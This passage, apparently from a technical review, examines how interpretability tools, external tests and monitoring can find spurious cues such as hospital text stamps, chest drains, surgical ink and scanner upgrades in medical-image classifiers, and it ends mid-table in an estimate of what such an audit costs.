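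Muhumuza and Kalenzi then edited the images. Covering the text with a grey square increased attention to the lungs almost eightfold, but also increased attention to the corner, because the square stood out. They therefore filled the corner with texture that matched its surroundings. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average in the affected images and barely changed in the others (a factor of 0.99). This is good evidence that the stamped text drew the head's attention. The same head behaved similarly on 79 per cent of 200 X-rays from NIH, and two other vision transformers had similar heads.

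ViT-Base had not learned to make diagnoses, so the researchers ran the ablation in two other vision transformers that had. One, trained on CheXpert, sorted X-rays into five classes, and the other detected pneumonia. The researchers also ablated three heads together in the five-class model. The table gives the share of X-rays whose predicted label changed.

| Classifier and ablation | All images | Affected images | Other images | p |
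|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, L8H10 | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| CheXpert, three heads | 10.0% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |
| Pneumonia, L8H10 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.435 |

Ablating these heads did not change more predictions for affected images than for the others, as it should have if a classifier relied on the text through them. The p-values mean that differences as large as those observed would often arise by chance even if the ablation affected both groups equally.

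### Redundant routes or no reliance

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the classifier carries information about the text along many redundant routes, so other parts of the network compensate for the missing heads. They argue that the three-head ablation rules out the alternative explanation that the information is unimportant. They consider the fault dangerous because tests of the model's output cannot detect it.

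Another interpretation is that the classifier encodes the text but does not rely on it. The ablation results cannot distinguish between these interpretations, as an invented example shows. Suppose three heads respond to the tag in the two-hospital network, and painting out the tag lowers the log-odds of pneumonia by 3.0 if the network relies on it. The table shows how far the log-odds would fall under different arrangements.

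| How the network uses the three heads | Ablate one | Ablate two | Ablate all three | Paint out the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It adds up their signals | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| It uses only the strongest signal, and all are equal | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| It ignores them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second network is dangerous and the third is harmless, but ablating one or two heads gives the same result in both. An auditor who knows all three heads can tell the networks apart by ablating all of them. Painting out the tag also distinguishes the networks, and it requires no knowledge of the heads.

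Muhumuza and Kalenzi had already made suitable edited images, but they measured only how the edit changed the head's attention, not whether it changed the diagnosis, so their claim that tests of the output cannot find the fault is untested. If the redundant-routes reading is right, simply comparing the diagnoses before and after the edit should find it.

Several details of the experiment weaken the redundant-routes interpretation. L8H10 attended to corner text before the network had learned anything from X-rays, so it cannot have developed as a shortcut to a diagnosis. When the researchers trained the whole network further on 200 X-rays, 98.4 per cent of the affected images remained affected. They suggest that training preserved the behaviour because the text helped to predict the labels. But if later layers ignored the head's output, changing the head would not have improved the predictions,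 so training could have preserved the behaviour anyway.

The paper also reports no check that L8H10 still attended to text in the two classifiers where it was ablated. The two extra heads were chosen because their attention was unusually focused, not because they responded to text, and neither placed more than about 9 per cent of its attention on one patch. Removing them is therefore a weak test of whether other heads carry information about the text. The text in the COVID-19 collection may also differ from the text in CheXpert, so a classifier that had learned to use Stanford's annotations might not have been able to use the text in these images.

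Ablating L8H10 changed only ten predictions in the CheXpert classifier, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. By a rough calculation, the true rate of change in affected images could be anywhere from about 7 percentage points lower to 6 points higher than in the others.

### What other networks suggest

Vision transformers have spare capacity. *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that they remain accurate with 30 to 50 per cent of their attention heads disabled at random. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that when a head is removed from a language model, later parts of the network often make up for some of the loss, but the output usually still changes slightly.

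There is also evidence that focused attention can be unimportant. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) compares two heads in a model for tabular data. Their attention in the first layer was about equally concentrated, but only one had a large effect when ablated. A review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), describes a similar result in machine translation, where some heads with readable patterns were dispensable and some with obscure patterns were critical. *Pruning as a Lens* (2026) finds that, for any one task, many heads in a vision transformer are either duplicated or inactive, which would fit either reading of L8H10.

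*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) shows how to measure redundancy directly in models that answer questions about pictures, using cases where the picture conflicts with what the model has learned about the world. In Qwen-VL 7B, the researchers identified 21 heads that favoured the learned answer. In 85.5 per cent of the examples where ablating the whole group changed the answer, no single-head ablation changed it. In PaliGemma 3B this share was only 35.3 per cent, and one head accounted for 60.3 per cent of the group's effect.

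Single ablations narrowed the learned answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points on the model's internal scale, even where the effect was spread over many heads. Muhumuza and Kalenzi mostly counted changed labels, which would miss this narrowing. They also report that the classifier's confidence fell by 0.0098 on average, but an average over all images doesn't show whether it fell more in the affected images.

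A simple experiment could settle whether the classifier relies on the text. The researchers could paint out the text on X-rays from the classifier's own training hospitals and compare the effect with that of painting over the background, as in the two-hospital audit. If painting out the text had no extra effect, the classifier would not be relying on it in those images. A clear extra effect would mean that it does rely on the text, and that the ablation failed because most of the information passed through parts of the model that were not ablated. The researchers could then ablate larger and larger groups of heads until the drop matched the one from painting out the text.

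### How concentrated a cue is

Removing single units can work only if a few units carry most of the cue's effect. In the invented audit of the two-hospital network, unit 212 carried 80 per cent of it. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, introduced a measure that helps to find such units, the neuron spurious score:

sᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ [Σ(bᵢⱼ ⊙ mⱼ) / Σ bᵢⱼ]

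Here bᵢⱼ is a binary heatmap for unit i on image j, and mⱼ marks the cue's pixels. The inner sums run over pixels and the outer one over N images. If a unit's heatmap covers 200 pixels and 150 of them lie on the cue, that image contributes 0.75. A unit whose heatmap lies entirely on the cue in every image scores 1.

They applied it to photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC collection. Coloured patches appear in 47 per cent of the training images of benign lesions and in none of those of malignant lesions, so a network can use a patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. In a ResNet-18, the scores of units in the last layer before the output ranged from 0 to 0.8. The units with the highest scores consistently responded to the patch, but many with mid-range scores responded to the patch in some images and the lesion in others.

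The researchers pasted patches onto images of malignant lesions to create the missing group for the test. The table compares the network's worst-group accuracy after different repairs.

| Repair | Worst-group accuracy | Average spurious score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.40 |
| Remove units that score above 0.7 | 40% | Not reported |
| Retrain only the last layer on balanced groups | 71% | 0.39 |
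| Prune connections throughout the network | 73% | 0.18 |

Removing the most obvious patch units barely helped, so most of the cue's effect must have passed through other units. Retraining the last layer worked far better. It hardly changed the units' average spurious score, but the layer learned to combine the same units differently. For a developer who has images of every group, retraining may be more practical than searching for units to remove, but someone must first identify the patch.

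The cue was even less concentrated in a vision transformer. Its average spurious score on the skin images was 0.23, and the researchers found no clear set of patch units, even though its worst-group accuracy was 16 per cent. A low score for every unit therefore does not mean that a network is safe. The score also depends on heatmaps, which tend to highlight conspicuous objects, and it counts a unit with an empty heatmap as 0. It measures where a unit is active, not whether the diagnosis depends on it.

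Le and colleagues also pruned the parts of the ResNet-18 that responded to benign lesions with patches. Its accuracy on malignant lesions was then similar with and without patches. But accuracy on malignant lesions without patches fell from 57 to about 49 per cent, and the researchers concluded that the pruned parts also carried information about malignancy. Some of the fall could instead be an expected result of removing the cue. In the training data, the absence of a patch nearly doubles the odds that a lesion is malignant, so a network that stops using patches loses information that helped it classify unpatched malignant lesions.

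Medical information can look much more concentrated than this. Nooralahzadeh, Bogensperger and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders*, found that for each clinical finding, ten of a CT model's 1,152 channels were enough to detect it as well as all the channels together. Setting a finding's ten channels to zero lowered its AUC about 20 times as much as the AUC of other findings. But if the AUC came from a probe that used only those ten channels, it was bound to fall sharply without them, and the test would not show whether the other 1,142 channels held the same information. Training a new probe on those other channels would show this, and an auditor who has ablated a suspected tag unit could run the same check for the tag.

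The choice of units to ablate matters too. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) found that, in language models, ablating a feature can have almost no effect on a behaviour that its activation tracks closely. In one test, a model completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature ranked first by a statistical measure barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Gradients correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97 per cent of single-feature ablations, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for a linear probe. If image classifiers behave similarly, an auditor who ranks units only by how well they separate tagged from untagged X-rays may choose the wrong ones to ablate.

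### Training a pneumothorax detector to ignore drains

If a cue is spread over several directions, a developer can try to suppress them all during training. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire tried this with chest drains in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (November 2026). They trained a classifier on 1,152 chest X-rays from CheXpert. Half showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and half showed neither, so the classifier could fit the labels by detecting either the pneumothorax or the drain used to treat it.

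A linear layer trained on the activations of RAD-DINO, an existing X-ray network that was kept fixed, had a worst-group accuracy of 33.3 per cent. The same kind of layer reached 56.0 per cent when drains were equally common in the training data for patients with and without a pneumothorax.

To find the cue, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best separated X-rays with and without a pneumothorax. They showed a language model each feature as a row of its five top images and asked it to score, from 0 to 10, whether the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. In a second, more general version of the instructions, they asked whether the feature marked something that was not itself evidence of a pneumothorax. With a cut-off of 8, the model flagged 24 features under the first version and 38 under the second. Both sets included drains,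 and the second also included heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders.

The flagged features then served to sort 600 other X-rays. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the researchers compared the 40 per cent with the highest activations of these features with the 40 per cent with the lowest. The average difference between the two sets gave a direction v that represented the suspected cues. They then trained the final layer again with an added penalty, which in its simplest form is

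L = R + λ⟨w, v⟩²

Here R is the usual loss, w is the list of weights in the final layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (2, 1), then ⟨w, v⟩ is 2 and the penalty is 4λ. Changing w to (2, −1.5) reduces the penalty to zero because the score no longer depends on v, although the activations still encode the drain.

Training against the flagged features raised worst-group accuracy to 56.0 per cent, the same as balanced training, and some versions exceeded it. Penalising eight directions worked better than penalising one. The researchers suggest that drains vary in position and course, or that the language model had found several different cues. In either case, removing a single direction might leave much of the problem in place.

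The method needed more knowledge of drains than its automatic search suggests. The researchers did not give the language model any drain labels, but they used them to balance the 600 X-rays and to choose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set. A developer who did not suspect drains could not have done either. The test set was small, with 25 patients in each group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 points. The versions that beat balanced training may have done so by chance.

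The penalty removed much of the harm done by the drains, but this small classifier was still poor at recognising a collapsed lung. Its worst-group accuracy was 56 per cent, which would be of little use in a hospital because random guessing would get about 50 per cent right in every group.

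## Systems in use: failures seen and failures an audit could prevent

Most of the evidence on spurious cues comes from research models that no hospital used in patient care. Much less is known about products on the market, partly because outsiders can rarely inspect them. The best-documented cases are classifiers for skin cancer and breast screening.

### Ink around a mole

Doctors often use violet dye to mark a skin lesion for removal. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler and colleagues, 2019) tested how this ink affected a neural network already approved as a medical device in Europe. The network is designed to detect melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, in dermoscopic images, which doctors take with a magnifying instrument that shows the deeper layers of the skin.

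The test covered 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas. The network classified 84.1 per cent of the moles as benign without ink but 45.8 per cent with it, so false positives rose from 17 to 58. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) describes such a case as "40% more false positives", but here the false-positive rate rose by about 40 percentage points and the number of false positives more than tripled. The network detected 22 melanomas without ink and all 23 with it, so a developer who counted only missed cancers would have thought that the ink helped.

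When the researchers cropped the images to remove the ink, the network classified 97.2 per cent of the moles as benign. That is better than its result on the uncropped images without ink, so cropping must have changed something else too. It may have removed other misleading details or made the mole fill more of the picture.

The likely explanation is that doctors ink the lesions that worry them, so ink appeared more often with melanoma in the training images. The three tools would have had a good chance of revealing this before release. Ink is easy to recognise, and if any unit responded mainly to it, its dataset examples would have shown violet marks beside many different lesions. Ablation might have been less helpful, because the coloured patches that Le and colleagues studied in skin images affected many units at once. The manufacturer could have confirmed the suspicion by adding ink to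 pictures of harmless moles, and a hospital could have done the same without access to the weights.

### Skin classifiers that respond to a pink tint

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, audited five skin classifiers without starting from a suspected cue. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the work later that year as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. Two of the five, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, were phone apps for the public. The other three were a reproduction of a well-known academic model called DeepDerm, an early version of a model whose later version had European approval, and an imitation of a competition winner. Stanford University's HAI research institute noted that the US Food and Drug Administration had not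 approved any image-based AI model for dermatology at the time.

The researchers trained an image generator for each classifier to produce two altered versions of a photograph, one that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Unlike the generators in the earlier COVID-19 study, which learned only from the X-rays, these learned from the classifier's outputs, and their training discouraged changes that did not affect those outputs. Two dermatologists then compared thousands of these pairs without knowing which classifier each came from, and listed the differences.

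All five classifiers relied on the darkness of the lesion, as dermatologists do. Some also responded to features outside the lesion, including hair, brown spots, the texture of the surrounding skin and an overall pink tint. To test the effect of the tint, the researchers shifted the colour of 20,260 images. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's melanoma score by up to 0.17 but raised Scanoma's. A change of lamp or camera setting could therefore lower one classifier's melanoma score for a mole while raising another's.

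Darker skin around the lesion also made the classifiers more likely to predict "malignant", especially the competition-style model, whose training images showed only light skin. The generated images could not show whether skin tone or dim lighting caused this, because both darken the picture.

The audit did not use feature visualisation, dataset examples for a unit, or ablation. Dataset examples would probably have revealed hair and brown spots. They might also have revealed the tint, since a person can notice that 50 photographs are all pinkish, though they could easily dismiss it. The researchers acknowledge that their method reveals little about features that are rare in the images examined, such as coloured patches. Dataset examples are better suited to rare features, because ranking a whole collection by one unit's activation can bring a few unusual images to the top.

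### New scanners and new software

Breast-screening products usually give each woman's mammograms a score, and the screening service recalls her for further tests if the score exceeds a threshold. Changes in equipment have disrupted these scores.

Mia, a product with European approval, scored 55,916 past screenings from north-east Scotland. At its maker's preset threshold, it would have recalled 47.7 per cent of the women, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0 per cent. The maker had not previously evaluated Mia on this model of machine, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, so it calculated a new threshold from local images.

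A second problem was that Mia's recall rate jumped on four of the five machines, on a different date for each. Records stored with the images showed that each jump followed an upgrade of the machine's software. Mia itself had not changed. Its monthly recall rate was between 8.3 and 13.2 per cent with the old software and between 23.8 and 38.6 per cent with the new, while the human readers' rate hardly moved. The staggered dates are good evidence that the upgrades caused the jumps, because a change in the patients would probably have affected all the machines at once. No woman was recalled unnecessarily, because Mia was reading old images.

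Google's system had trouble with the same model of machine. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested it on past mammograms from 115,973 women. It would have recalled 10.9 per cent of those scanned on the Selenia Dimensions and 6.3 per cent of those scanned on an older Hologic model. This comparison is weaker than the Scottish one because the two machines scanned different women.

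Kelly and colleagues then ran the system at 12 London sites without letting its scores influence anyone's care. At the two services that ran these sites, it would have recalled 11.3 and 12.3 per cent of women, compared with 3.8 and 5.3 per cent for the first human reader. After about two weeks, the researchers changed the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent. The original threshold had been set using images from 2016, and they attribute the excess to newer machines, more selective human readers and a different mix of patients since then.

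The AUC was 0.98 both in the past data and in the London run, so an auditor who looked only at the AUC would have seen no problem. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the threshold is 0.30 and new software adds 0.10 to every score, the order stays the same, but the service now recalls every woman whose score used to be between 0.20 and 0.30.

These shifts may not involve a spurious cue. Nobody has shown that either system learned to associate a scanner with cancer, and a network can also perform badly on a texture that was absent from its training images. The three tools would probably not have revealed the Scottish fault before release, because no dataset example could come from software that did not yet exist. The maker might have learned from image edits that an upgrade could cause trouble, if small changes in contrast or sharpness had moved many scores across the threshold.

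### What recalls reveal

US recall records show no clear case of a product withdrawn for relying on a spurious cue. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that companies had recalled 40 of 691 devices, some of them several times, for 113 recalls in total. Software problems accounted for 85 of these, including scans lost or sent to several patients. Another 26 involved physical or other harm to patients, such as noise loud enough to damage hearing.

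*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) examined 903 devices. The most frequently reported problem was that people had not used the software as the manufacturer expected (12 recalled devices), followed by faults in the software's operation (11) and unexpected or doubtful output (10).

A spurious cue could have caused some of the failures in the last category, because "unexpected output" describes what the user saw and not why it happened. Many such faults may also never lead to a recall. If a pneumothorax detector misses a patient who has no chest drain, the doctor sees one wrong answer, and someone would have to compare many patients with and without drains to see the pattern. The lack of recalls is therefore weak evidence that products are free of spurious cues.

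### Which failures an audit could prevent

An audit with the three tools is most likely to prevent a failure if a person can recognise the cue and the auditor's images contain it. The surgical ink meets both conditions. The product would have failed most often at clinics that inked harmless moles before photographing them, and the manufacturer could have warned those clinics or retrained the network. Hospital tags on X-rays are similar, although the evidence for them comes from research models.

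An audit could also prevent models from mistaking signs of treatment for signs of disease. Chest drains, for example, are visible in the images, and radiologists know that they are inserted after the diagnosis. The known examples are again research models, not products. The auditor needs to sort the images by treatment as well as by diagnosis, because a drain beside a collapsed lung does not look out of place.

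An audit may miss diffuse traces of a scanner or its software, because people can rarely recognise them in dataset examples. The Scottish upgrade shows how much damage such a trace can do, though it altered scores generally and did not make the network use signs of a particular hospital as evidence of disease.

An auditor cannot find some other failures with any of the three tools. For example, some images are too poor to read. Kelly and colleagues excluded mammograms that needed repeating, and their proposed workflow keeps a second human reader for cases that the AI cannot process. An auditor can blur or darken test images to see how the scores respond, but cannot learn from the network how carefully a clinic's staff will take pictures. The auditor also cannot learn from it how staff will use the product, which was the most common problem among the recalled devices.

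A network that seems sound can also fail when the mix of patients changes. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, retrained ten published designs on 20,515 X-rays from 25 British hospitals. The retrained networks did adequately on British patients, about as well as radiologists, but often failed when patients had other lung diseases that resemble COVID-19. These were research models, but a product could fail in the same way.

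Suppose a network detects pneumonia of any kind and labels it COVID-19. If 80 of every 100 pneumonia patients at a hospital have COVID-19, 80 per cent of the network's COVID-19 diagnoses are correct. If that share later falls to 10 in 100, only 10 per cent are correct, although the network and the X-rays look the same. Dataset examples would show diseased lungs throughout, which would reassure most auditors. A careful radiologist might notice that some patients had other infections, but only if the records named those infections.

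### External and subgroup tests

External testing catches failures whose cause nobody has guessed. All five skin classifiers performed poorly on images from Stanford's clinics, none of which had been used to train them. The models that Harkness and colleagues tested did poorly on 852 X-rays from a hospital in Granada. Their poor performance is hard to interpret because the X-rays were already cropped, showed only one view and came from one type of scanner. An external test also covers only the sites and equipment that exist at the time, and it can miss cues such as chest drains.

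Subgroup tests can reveal a fault that an average hides. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026) warns that medical AI may amplify bias against demographic groups. Kelly and colleagues found no systematic disparity by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density, but did find the difference between scanners, which tests by age and ethnicity alone would have missed. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examines seven technical properties that could also define subgroups, including machine version, compression force and X-ray exposure.

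The main limit is the number of patients. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison with human readers needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each subgroup, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Their London run lasted about eight weeks and included 73 such cancers. At that rate, a subgroup with a tenth of the women would need more than three years to reach 150.

### Monitoring after release

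Monitoring can catch changes that happen after all other testing has ended. A service can track the recall rate without waiting to learn who has cancer, which is why the London researchers could reset the threshold within weeks. The effect of the Scottish upgrade would also have shown up in the recall rate.

Accuracy takes much longer to monitor. Some cancers are found only between screenings or at the next one, and Kelly and colleagues followed the women in their past data for up to 39 months. The weekly figures in London also varied so much that a gradual decline would have been hard to detect. The recall rate could also stay stable if a network began to miss some cancers but raised an equal number of extra false alarms. Monitoring finds a fault only after patients have been exposed to it, unless the service first runs the system silently, as the London sites did.

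### Checking the data before training

Developers can also check a dataset for bias before they train a model on it. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA designed G-AUDIT for this and described it in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025). ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported its formal publication in July 2026. The tool calculates two numbers for each attribute recorded with the images, such as the patient's age or the clinic.

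Utility measures how much the attribute helps to predict the diagnosis:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Here A is the attribute and Y is the diagnosis. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis for someone who knows only how common it is, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once they also know the attribute. In the first two-hospital example, H(Y) is the average loss without the tag, 0.69, and H(Y | A) is the average loss with it, 0.41, so the tag's utility is 0.28. Drenkow and colleagues also rescale the result so that a perfect predictor scores 1, which would give the tag about 0.4.

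Detectability measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the image. Where the disease affects the image, the researchers train separate networks on patients with and without the disease, so that they do not mistake its effects for traces of the hospital.

They applied the tool to the ISIC 2019 collection, which has 25,331 training images of skin lesions:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
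|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year, height and width are the most worrying because they score highly on both measures. They probably stand in for the camera or the clinic. The networks could still detect the original height after the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions, so the images must have kept some other trace of their source. An auditor looking at dataset examples could easily miss that trace.

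To show how much a utility of 0.05 could matter, the researchers planted an artificial mark with similar utility, trained a classifier, and reversed the link between mark and diagnosis in the test images. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, since the mark was perfectly detectable and real links seldom reverse completely.

The tool does not examine a trained classifier, so it cannot show whether the classifier relies on an attribute. It also tests only attributes that someone has recorded. Drenkow and colleagues write that it would have detected chest drains automatically, but it could do so only if the images were labelled for drains. Their skin analysis did not include the coloured patches that appear beside many benign lesions in ISIC images, so it could not flag them. Dataset examples might have revealed the patches without any label.

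A different gap concerns skin colour, which had zero utility even though darker surrounding skin raised the melanoma scores of the classifiers that DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited. A network can perform badly on dark skin because its training data include too little of it, even if skin colour does not predict the diagnosis in those data.

The table gives a rough judgement of whether each method would catch five failures. "If recorded" means the method would catch the failure only if someone had labelled the cue or condition.

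| Failure | Three tools | External test | Subgroup test | Data check | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink on harmless moles | Probably | If the new site uses ink | If recorded | If recorded | Possibly, from extra false alarms |
| Chest drain mistaken for disease | Probably | Often not | If recorded | If recorded | Slowly |
| Scanner software upgrade | Unlikely | Only after the upgrade | Only after the upgrade | No | Quickly |
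| More patients with similar diseases | Unlikely | If the new site has them | If recorded | No | Slowly |
| Staff misuse | No | No | No | No | Sometimes |

The three tools are most useful when the cue is visible but nobody has recorded it. The other methods might show that something was wrong with the ink-reading network, but someone would have to guess that the cue was ink. Monitoring is clearly better for scanner upgrades.

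### Device rules and access to the weights

As of December 2026, neither US nor EU device rules specifically require feature visualisation, dataset examples or ablation. The US FDA often clears a new device by comparing it with one already on the market. Of the 903 devices in the 2026 recall study, 218 had no clinical performance study. Derek Nguyen, a radiologist at Duke University, told Healthcare in Europe that the FDA "does not require diverse datasets for validation".

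US rules require more explanation once something goes wrong. According to *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a company that starts a recall must give its reason, and its procedures must include investigating the causes of faults. A company can also agree with the FDA in advance on a plan for later changes to its product. Kelly and colleagues recommend such plans as part of continuous monitoring. A plan could cover a new threshold after a scanner upgrade, for example.

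In the European Union, manufacturers of medical devices must provide clinical evidence and continue to monitor a device after release. An independent organisation, called a notified body, reviews most diagnostic software before it goes on sale. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias, and it lets a notified body see a trained model's parameters if other evidence proves insufficient. But these provisions were not due to apply to medical devices until August 2027.

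Only notified bodies get that access, so hospitals and independent researchers still need the manufacturer's consent. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues obtained the weights of both phone apps, but the developers of other prominent skin classifiers refused to share theirs. In the Scottish evaluation, Mia's maker ran the product and supplied only the scores. An auditor could use these to detect the effect of the software upgrade, but not to examine or switch off individual units.

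## What an audit costs

If a manufacturer shares a network's weights, computing is the cheapest part of an audit. Most of the money goes to readers who look at pictures of the units, radiologists who judge the suspicious ones, and engineers who test the suspected cues and repair the network.

### Paying people to look at pictures

For their ImageNet survey, Singla and Feizi paid crowd workers $0.10 per judgement, or about $8 an hour, so each judgement took about 45 seconds. Five workers judged each of 1,160 features, which makes 5,800 judgements and $580 in pay, or less than $4 for each of the 160 spurious features found. The paper also reports that 205 workers completed an average of 5.66 tasks each, which makes only 1,160 judgements, so the real total may have been lower.

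Neuhaus and colleagues needed even less time. A machine learning researcher spent about 45 seconds per class looking at ten components, and finished all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours. A second person checked only the 337 components the first had marked, and rejected 15. X-rays would take longer because they are harder to read than everyday photographs.

Computing is a small part of an audit's cost. Neuhaus and colleagues synthesised 128 images per class with 200 gradient steps each, or 25.6 million steps in all, but graphics processors can run that many steps at little cost. Zimmermann and colleagues spent about $12,000 on crowd workers and platform fees for their reader study of nine networks, and about $300 on electricity.

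An auditor could reasonably start with real images and synthesise others only for the units that remain doubtful. When Singla and Feizi asked their workers to explain their answers, the workers mentioned the "highlighted" regions of real photographs more than 1,200 times, but the "amplified" images, which an optimiser had altered, only 29 times. The instructions had told them to use the amplified images only when the highlighted regions were unclear, so the count does not show that the amplified images were useless.

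### Automated labels

An AI model can write the first description of each unit. MAIA, for example, is an agent that views a unit's dataset examples, tests the unit on images it generates or edits, and revises its description. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, paid about $65 for MAIA's descriptions of 100 units in a ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 units in a vision transformer. These prices include retries for roughly 10 and 20 units, respectively, where the first attempt produced nothing.

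Crowd workers then marked which photographs contained the thing described. For MAIA's descriptions, these marks had an average correlation of 0.12 with the unit's activation. A simpler method that picks from a fixed list of concepts reached 0.19, so the extra experiments did not produce better descriptions.

Checking a description can cost more than writing it. Having three workers mark every photograph in the collection would have cost about $600 per description. The researchers cut this to $0.72 by choosing 90 informative photographs and having two workers mark each one. But even for plain concepts such as "lizard", about 13 per cent of individual answers were wrong, and the researchers warn that specialised subjects may need expert raters. At $240 an hour and 10 seconds per judgement, a radiologist would cost $120 for the same 180 judgements.

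*AnyBottle* (2026) notes that an agent like MAIA is impractical for thousands of sparse autoencoder features but affordable for a handful. At the prices above, describing all 12,288 features in Goodfire's chest-drain experiment would cost $8,000 to $14,000, and describing the 120 on its shortlist would cost $78 to $139. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* used a simpler method, in which the language model Claude Opus 5.5 rated each of the 120 from one row of pictures.

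Newer procedures can be much cheaper. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) reports a cost of $0.006 per feature for four rounds of testing with a small model, and projects less than $0.13 per feature with the most capable models. However, these were features of language models, so the labelling model processed text rather than images.

Another approach is to experiment on the whole classifier rather than on individual units. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces an agent that proposes a cue, tests it on generated and edited images, and starts another round if its conclusion fails to predict the classifier's scores on new images. A run of ten rounds costs at most about $3. Each round takes 10 to 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and most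 runs stop after two to four rounds. The agent needs the classifier's scores but not its weights, so a hospital without the weights could use such an agent if it also had an image generator that can produce convincing X-rays.

Testing thousands of words, as Janizek and colleagues did with Visual Concept Ranking, is also quick. One layer took 60 to 90 seconds on a consumer graphics card with 328 skin images. Going from 500 words to 20,000 added only 8 seconds, because most of the time went to loading the model and running it on the images. Time grows in proportion to the number of images, so 20,000 images would take roughly an hour to an hour and a half. Someone still has to check the images behind each influential word, since "tattoo" turned out to mean biopsy ink.

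### An estimate for one chest X-ray classifier

Suppose an outside auditor examines a pneumonia classifier with 1,000 units in its last layer before the score, and considers three plans:

- A trained reader looks at all 1,000 units.
- The reader looks only at the 100 most influential units, ranked by weight multiplied by typical activation.
- A language model looks at all 1,000 units and passes the 100 most suspicious to the reader.

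The next table lists the assumptions. The pay rates, working times and computing speeds are guesses, which a reader can replace with local figures.

| Item | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Pay per hour | Reader $60, engineer $120, radiologist $240 |
| Graphics processor | $2 an hour, for 600 forward passes or 200 gradient steps a second |
| Set-up | 40 hours for an engineer, and one minute of a radiologist's time for each of 400 test X-rays |
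| Dataset examples | One forward pass for each of 20,000 X-rays |
| Synthetic images | Four for each unit the reader views, with 2,560 steps each |
| Language model | 21,000 tokens in and 600 out per unit |
| Reading | 2 minutes per unit |
| Suspects | 10 per cent of the units the reader views, or half of the language model's shortlist |
| Radiologist's review | 10 minutes per suspect |
| Tests | One distinct cue for every five suspects, and 4 hours of an engineer's time per cue |

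The set-up covers getting the model to run, recording its activations, confirming the diagnoses on the test X-rays and writing up the results, but not any fee for the weights or the images. The 2,560 steps come from *Feature Visualization*. The reader gets four images because a single one may show only one of the things that activate a unit.

Language model providers charge by the token, a small piece of text or image. The estimate allows 1,000 tokens for each of a unit's top 20 X-rays and 1,000 for the instructions. It uses the list prices for Claude Opus 4.6. *Insights Generator* (2026) gives these as $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

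In the ImageNet surveys, people marked 14 per cent of features as spurious under the looser criteria and 3 per cent under the stricter ones, so 10 per cent is a mid-range guess. An engineer would spend the four hours per cue painting the cue out of the test X-rays, making control edits to the background, and comparing the scores.

| Item | All 1,000 units | 100 most influential | Language model's 100 |
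|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | $6,400 | $6,400 | $6,400 |
| Computing | $28 | $3 | $3 |
| Language model | $0 | $0 | $120 |
| Reader | $2,000 | $200 | $200 |
| Radiologist's review | $4,000 | $400 | $2,000 |
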